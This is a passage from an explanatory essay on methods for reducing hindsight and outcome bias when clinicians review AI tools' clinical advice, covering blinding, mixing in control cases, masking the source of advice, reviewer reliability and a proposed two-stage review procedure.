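Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more severely when they cause more harm, partly because judges seldom know exactly what someone knew. A court or hospital may therefore consider the injury when deciding on compensation or discipline. Reviewers assessing whether an AI's advice was sound have no such reason to judge it by the injury.

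Fischhoff worried mainly that hindsight bias prevents people from learning. If a failure seems easy to foresee in retrospect, people can blame it on carelessness without questioning the assumptions behind the decision. In the clinic with 200 unheeded warnings, a team that blames one doctor for missing an obvious signal may tell her to be more careful and see no reason to ask why doctors set aside so many warnings, or whether the tool could separate the ten patients who needed hospital treatment from the 190 who didn't.

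## Tests of ways to reduce bias in case review

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome helps little. Fischhoff's students still overestimated how likely the reported result had been when he asked them to answer as if they had never heard it. Researchers have therefore tried changing what reviewers see, what they write down and how many of them judge each case. Nearly all the tests below used diagnosis and care without AI, so a clinic that applies their findings to AI advice is extrapolating.

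### Giving reasons for the other diagnoses

People who know how a case ended tend to notice the facts that fit the ending. Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, tested a remedy on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses. Some did not know which diagnosis was correct. The others learned that a particular one was correct and had to give the estimates they would have made without knowing this. Some participants also had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might be right. Among those who knew the answer, giving reasons made hindsight bias less common but did not eliminate it.

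Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed the research on hindsight bias and also concluded that it shrinks when people consider other explanations for what happened. This is probably because arguing for another diagnosis reminds them of the facts that once pointed to it. General reflection may not do this, since the Dutch supervisors who wrote careful feedback on a trainee's reasoning did not significantly change their scores afterwards.

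The exercise takes a reviewer a minute or two. In the case of the woman with heart failure who fainted on a higher diuretic dose, each reviewer would write one reason for doubling the dose and one for leaving it unchanged. This should help them estimate how likely fainting had seemed beforehand. It may do less to reduce outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey found even when participants knew the exact probabilities.

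### Rating the case before learning the outcome

An outcome cannot influence reviewers who have not heard it, so a live meeting can pause to collect their first ratings before announcing the outcome. Dawson and colleagues showed that this is possible in an experiment at clinicopathologic conferences. According to Collins, in *Hindsight*, they interrupted eight conferences to collect the estimates.

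The pause takes only a few minutes, but preparing the file takes longer. Someone has to remove everything that staff added after the decision, including later test results and letters from other hospitals. The first graph reviewers see should also stop on the day of the decision. Roese and Vohs warn that new tools for visualising data may increase hindsight bias. When a chart of three months of glucose readings ends in a plunge, the ordinary dips before it look like the start of a decline.

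Reviewers can still guess a patient's outcome when it has been carefully removed from the file. If a clinic discusses only patients who came to harm, reviewers will assume the outcome was bad.

### Mixing harmed patients with others

Breast screening programmes have dealt with bias in case review for decades. When doctors diagnose an interval cancer, which is a cancer found after a normal screening result and before the next screening, radiologists re-read the earlier mammogram to see whether the original readers missed it. A fully informed radiologist knows that the woman had cancer and where it was.

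Some reviews hide only the cancer's location at first. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at the screening image before the diagnostic one "to limit hindsight bias". In *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, Vandendaele, Jidkova and colleagues (2022) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 210 women whose cancer was detected at a later screening. An experienced radiologist saw the earlier mammogram alone, then with the later one, and finally with the clinical information as well. The review classed 45% of the earlier mammograms as free of suspicious lesions, 37% as showing minimal signs and 19% as showing a clearly visible tumour. Every image came from a woman with cancer, so a reader who knew this had a reason to keep looking for signs of it.

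Mixing in images from healthy women also hides which women were later diagnosed with cancer. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, researchers mixed 90 normal mammograms with the interval cancers so that the three radiologists would not expect to find something every time. A more thorough method is to add the old mammograms to a radiologist's everyday work without telling them. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study that did this and found that informed readers classified some cancers as visible more often than unsuspecting readers did.

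The pilot covered 21 cancers. Informed radiologists marked six of them as positive more often than uninformed radiologists did, and detection was the same for 14. One uninformed radiologist noticed the remaining cancer, which none of the informed radiologists saw. A comparison of 59 interval cancers had a similar overall result. When reviewers saw only cancer cases, at most 20 (34%) counted as missed, but when they saw the cancers mixed with normal mammograms, the number fell to 13 (22%). Both studies are small, but in the second, knowing that every patient had cancer may have raised the apparent number of mistakes by about half, even though the images were the same.

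These results come from image reading, which is a favourable setting for the method. A mammogram shows nothing that happened after it was taken, and later tests confirm that the woman had cancer. The method is harder to apply to a dosing suggestion, because the accompanying notes may hint at later events and no laboratory test can confirm that the suggestion was unsound.

Mixing harmed patients' files with ordinary ones also gives a clinic a baseline. For example, reviewers who don't know any outcomes might call the AI's suggestion unsound for 5 of 10 harmed patients (50%) and 12 of 30 others (40%). The team could then see that the AI's advice to the harmed patients was not much worse than usual, which they couldn't tell from the 50% alone. Either the tool gives poor advice generally or the reviewers are strict. However, adding three ordinary files for every harmed patient gives reviewers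 four times as much to read.

### Hiding whether advice came from a person or an AI

Reviewers may also be influenced by who gave the advice. A doctor who distrusts software might rate its suggestions lower, while someone who works for the developer might rate them higher. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) ran a large adjudication in which reviewers knew the source of the advice (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*).

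The visits took place at a virtual urgent care clinic that Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre, ran with software from the company K Health. Patients answered about 25 questions in an app, and the AI proposed a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician who could see these suggestions then spoke to the patient by video. The AI's recommendations fully matched the physician's in 262 of 461 visits. Four physicians with at least ten years' experience re-examined all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements. Each case went to two of them, who scored it separately, spending about 20 minutes on it. They rated the AI's plan and the physician's plan as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful.

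After weighting for the sampling, reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's plans and 67.1% of the physicians' plans as optimal. The AI's plan scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%. The AI was better at ordering the right tests and following guidelines, while the physicians were better at avoiding needless emergency department visits and adjusting when a patient's story changed.

The reviewers could recognise the AI's plans by their structured format, a weakness that Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge. Dinerstein (2025), in *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, and Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, criticise it. Shahriar adds that K Health sponsored the study and took part in the adjudication, and that eight of its employees are authors. A fairly small bias could account for the AI's lead, since the AI and the physicians would have tied if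 reviewers had favoured the physician instead of the AI in 22 of the 461 visits, about 5%. Nobody knows whether there was any bias, or whether it was that large.

Dinerstein also objects that the study included only visits where the AI was confident. The AI withheld its advice in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, and those may have been the hardest. An "optimal" rating required following guidelines, which favours software that includes rules based on them. But the reviewers also read the transcript of the video visit, which took place after the AI had made its suggestions, so the AI's plan could lose marks for not addressing something the patient first mentioned to the physician.

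The study collected no follow-up data, so it cannot show whether patients would have recovered sooner on the plans that reviewers preferred. But because reviewers were not given the outcomes, outcome bias probably had little effect on their scores.

Zeltzer and colleagues did not mask the source because the formats differed so much, but an assistant could have rewritten both plans as short lists under the same headings. Rewriting takes time and may remove something useful, such as the AI's stated uncertainty or the physician's reason. Reviewers may also still recognise a colleague's preferred drug or a program's tendency to order one more test. A clinic can check by asking reviewers to guess which plan came from the AI. Over 40 files, they should be right about 20 times by chance, so 30 correct guesses would show that the masking had not worked.

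Masking has to end because reviewers cannot judge whether a doctor was right to override the AI until they know what the AI advised. They can score the doctor's plan and the AI's plan first, then learn which is which.

### How many reviewers one case needs

In 114 of the 199 disagreements at Cedars-Sinai, the first two reviewers' ratings of at least one plan differed by more than one level, for instance "optimal" against "inadequate". A third reviewer then joined them for a discussion, after which each recorded a final score. Shahriar asks why experts differed so widely over such simple complaints, and whether the discussions tended to favour the AI or the physicians, but the article contains no answer to either question.

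Zeltzer and colleagues report good agreement on the final scores, 0.756 after correction for chance. But discussion can make reviewers agree without making their judgement more dependable. In an experiment with 95 hospital records, 13 physicians rated the quality of care, discussed their differences in pairs and rated it again. Reliability rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between physicians who had taken part in different discussions. Discussion had brought partners closer together but had done little to bring different pairs into agreement. A new panel's agreement with the Cedars-Sinai reviewers might therefore be lower than 0.756.

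Reliability here means how far ratings reflect differences between cases rather than between reviewers. Hayward and Hofer (2001) collected 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, in which reviewers judged whether better care would have prevented each death. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, list the reliability of those judgements as 0.34. Across the 23 studies in their review, the reliability of a single review of a death ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a meta-analysis of peer review that found an average reliability of 0.31, so 0.3 is a reasonable starting point.

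Averaging several independent ratings improves reliability, because one reviewer's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k reviewers when a single reviewer has reliability r:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3 and six reviewers, R = 1.8 ÷ 2.5 = 0.72. With five reviewers, R is only 0.68, so a clinic that wants at least 0.7 needs six.

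| Independent reviewers | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the reliability of a single review. A clinic would need 21 reviewers at the low end of the range that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found, and 3 at the high end. For decisions with serious consequences, such as imposing sanctions, they calculate that a case needs 8 to 17 reviews if the reliability of a single review is 0.35. In the formula, 8 reviews give a combined reliability of about 0.8, and 17 give about 0.9.

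Adding reviewers does not remove a bias they all share. If six reviewers know that the patient died and each takes a point off for it, their average is a point too low, and they may agree more closely than if they had not known. The formula also assumes that reviewers err independently, which colleagues may not do. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (Ryder, Carey and colleagues, 2022) compared peer reviews across the US veterans' health system. A facility's findings closely followed its own findings from the previous year but were unrelated to its quality measures. The measures may have missed problems that the reviewers saw, or each facility may have its own habits of judging, which adding more of its own staff would not correct.

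Having six reviewers read the same file makes sense when the question is about one patient. To estimate how often a tool gives unsound advice, it is better to review more files, with fewer reviews of each. With 60 reviews available and a single-review reliability of 0.3, reading 60 files once each gives an average rating with a standard error about 37% smaller than reading ten files six times each. Several people should share the 60 files so that the result does not depend on one person's strictness.

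### A two-stage review

A chronic-disease clinic or a tumour board could combine these remedies in a two-stage review. Reviewers would first see only what the staff knew at the time, and then learn the outcome. The table marks a step as "tested" if researchers have compared judgements with and without it, though none of these comparisons involved AI advice. "Borrowed" means that researchers or hospitals use the step in ordinary case review but have not shown that it reduces bias.

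| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| **Stage one: what was known at the time** | |
| A coordinator selects the harmed patients and adds a random sample of others | Tested, on mammograms |
| The coordinator removes everything added to the file after the decision | Tested, in experiments where some clinicians rated care without an ending |
| If the AI and the doctor proposed different plans, reviewers score both without knowing the source | Untested as a remedy, though the Bangkok panel worked this way |
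| Each reviewer writes one reason for each plan and estimates the chance of harm | Reasons tested, on diagnoses; writing down a risk estimate untested |
| The coordinator reveals the source, and reviewers rate the AI's suggestion and the doctor's response separately | Borrowed, from reviews of medication alerts |
| Reviewers work alone, and a third joins if two scores are far apart | Borrowed |
| **Stage two: the outcome** | |
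| Reviewers learn what happened and may change their ratings | Borrowed, from mammogram reviews |
| They record each change and the reason for it | Untested |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence, on AI advice or anything else. The closest model is the review in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, where five radiologists first read 110 examinations blinded. All five saw nothing suspicious in 53, which they classed as true negatives without discussion. They then discussed the other 57 together, with the later images and laboratory findings available. This let them skip discussion of almost half of the examinations, but they would not have caught a sign that all five had missed in the first reading. A clinic that copies this shortcut should also send a few of the unanimously negative cases to the second stage.

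The woman with heart failure shows how the form would work. Her doctor followed the AI and doubled the diuretic, so there is only one plan to score. In stage one, a reviewer calls both the suggestion and the doctor's response "reasonable", puts the chance of fainting at 5%, and writes that her swollen ankles favoured the higher dose while her age favoured the lower one. In stage two he learns that she fainted and broke her wrist, and he wants to change "reasonable" to "inadequate" for the suggestion. The form gives him three possible reasons:

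- He overlooked a fact that was already in the file.
- He has learned something new about the tool or the treatment.
- He has no new fact, but the decision now looks worse.

As in the earlier discussion of her case, only an overlooked fact, such as the low blood pressure reading, should change the original rating. The clinic can use new knowledge for future patients. If a rating changes without any new fact, the coordinator counts the change as a probable effect of the outcome. The coordinator should keep both sets of ratings, as Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend when clinicians check an AI judge. They also recommend that clinicians make their first ratings without seeing one another's scores, and that a rule for disagreements be agreed in advance.

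After a few months, the clinic could compare how often ratings fell after bad outcomes and rose after good ones. This would only roughly measure the clinic's outcome bias, since reviewers who must explain a change may avoid making one.

### Objections

In a small clinic, the reviewers may remember the patient. Tumour board members were all present when the group made its recommendation, and removing the outcome from the file cannot make them forget that a patient died. Two hospitals could exchange files, but outside reviewers may not know that the local radiotherapy machine has a three-month queue. Internal review may be less of a problem than it seems. In the comparison of 59 interval cancers, internal and external reviewers produced similar results, though the researchers thought this might be because time had passed since the cases occurred or because the internal reviewers knew that outsiders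 were taking part. A clinic can wait some months before the review, ask reviewers to declare any patient they recognise, and analyse those ratings separately. The treating doctor should not rate her own case, but she should write down her reasons before stage one if she did not record them at the time.

A more serious objection is that blinding hides facts the team needs in order to learn. The ambulance report led the diabetes clinic to the old kidney test, and reviewers who never saw the report might have missed the test's date. Stage two exists for this reason, and its findings should carry equal weight in the record. The procedure is also too slow for an emergency. If a tool may be giving dangerous doses today, the clinic has to investigate with every available fact and restrict the tool if necessary, as in Mui and colleagues' procedure. Blinded ratings can come later, when reviewers judge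 the tool's suggestion.

The remaining objection is the time that reviews take. A clinic might review the files of four harmed patients and eight others each month. If two reviewers read each file and a third reads about 40% of them, as at Cedars-Sinai, the clinic needs about 29 reviews. At 20 minutes each, these would take clinicians nearly ten hours a month, before any discussion. Six reviewers per file would take 24 hours. Researchers can collect that many reviews per file for a limited period, but few clinics could do so every month. To test a review form for chronic disease, Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling quality of care*, collected 496 reviews of 70 patients' records, or about seven per record.

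A clinic with less time can keep the quickest steps. Reviewers can write down a rating and a reason for each option before hearing the outcome, which adds a few minutes to an existing meeting. Even two or three randomly chosen files a month would show them some ordinary cases. With only two reviewers, though, the average rating has a reliability of about 0.46. That may be enough to choose cases for longer discussion, but it is too low to justify disciplining a doctor or withdrawing a tool based on one file.
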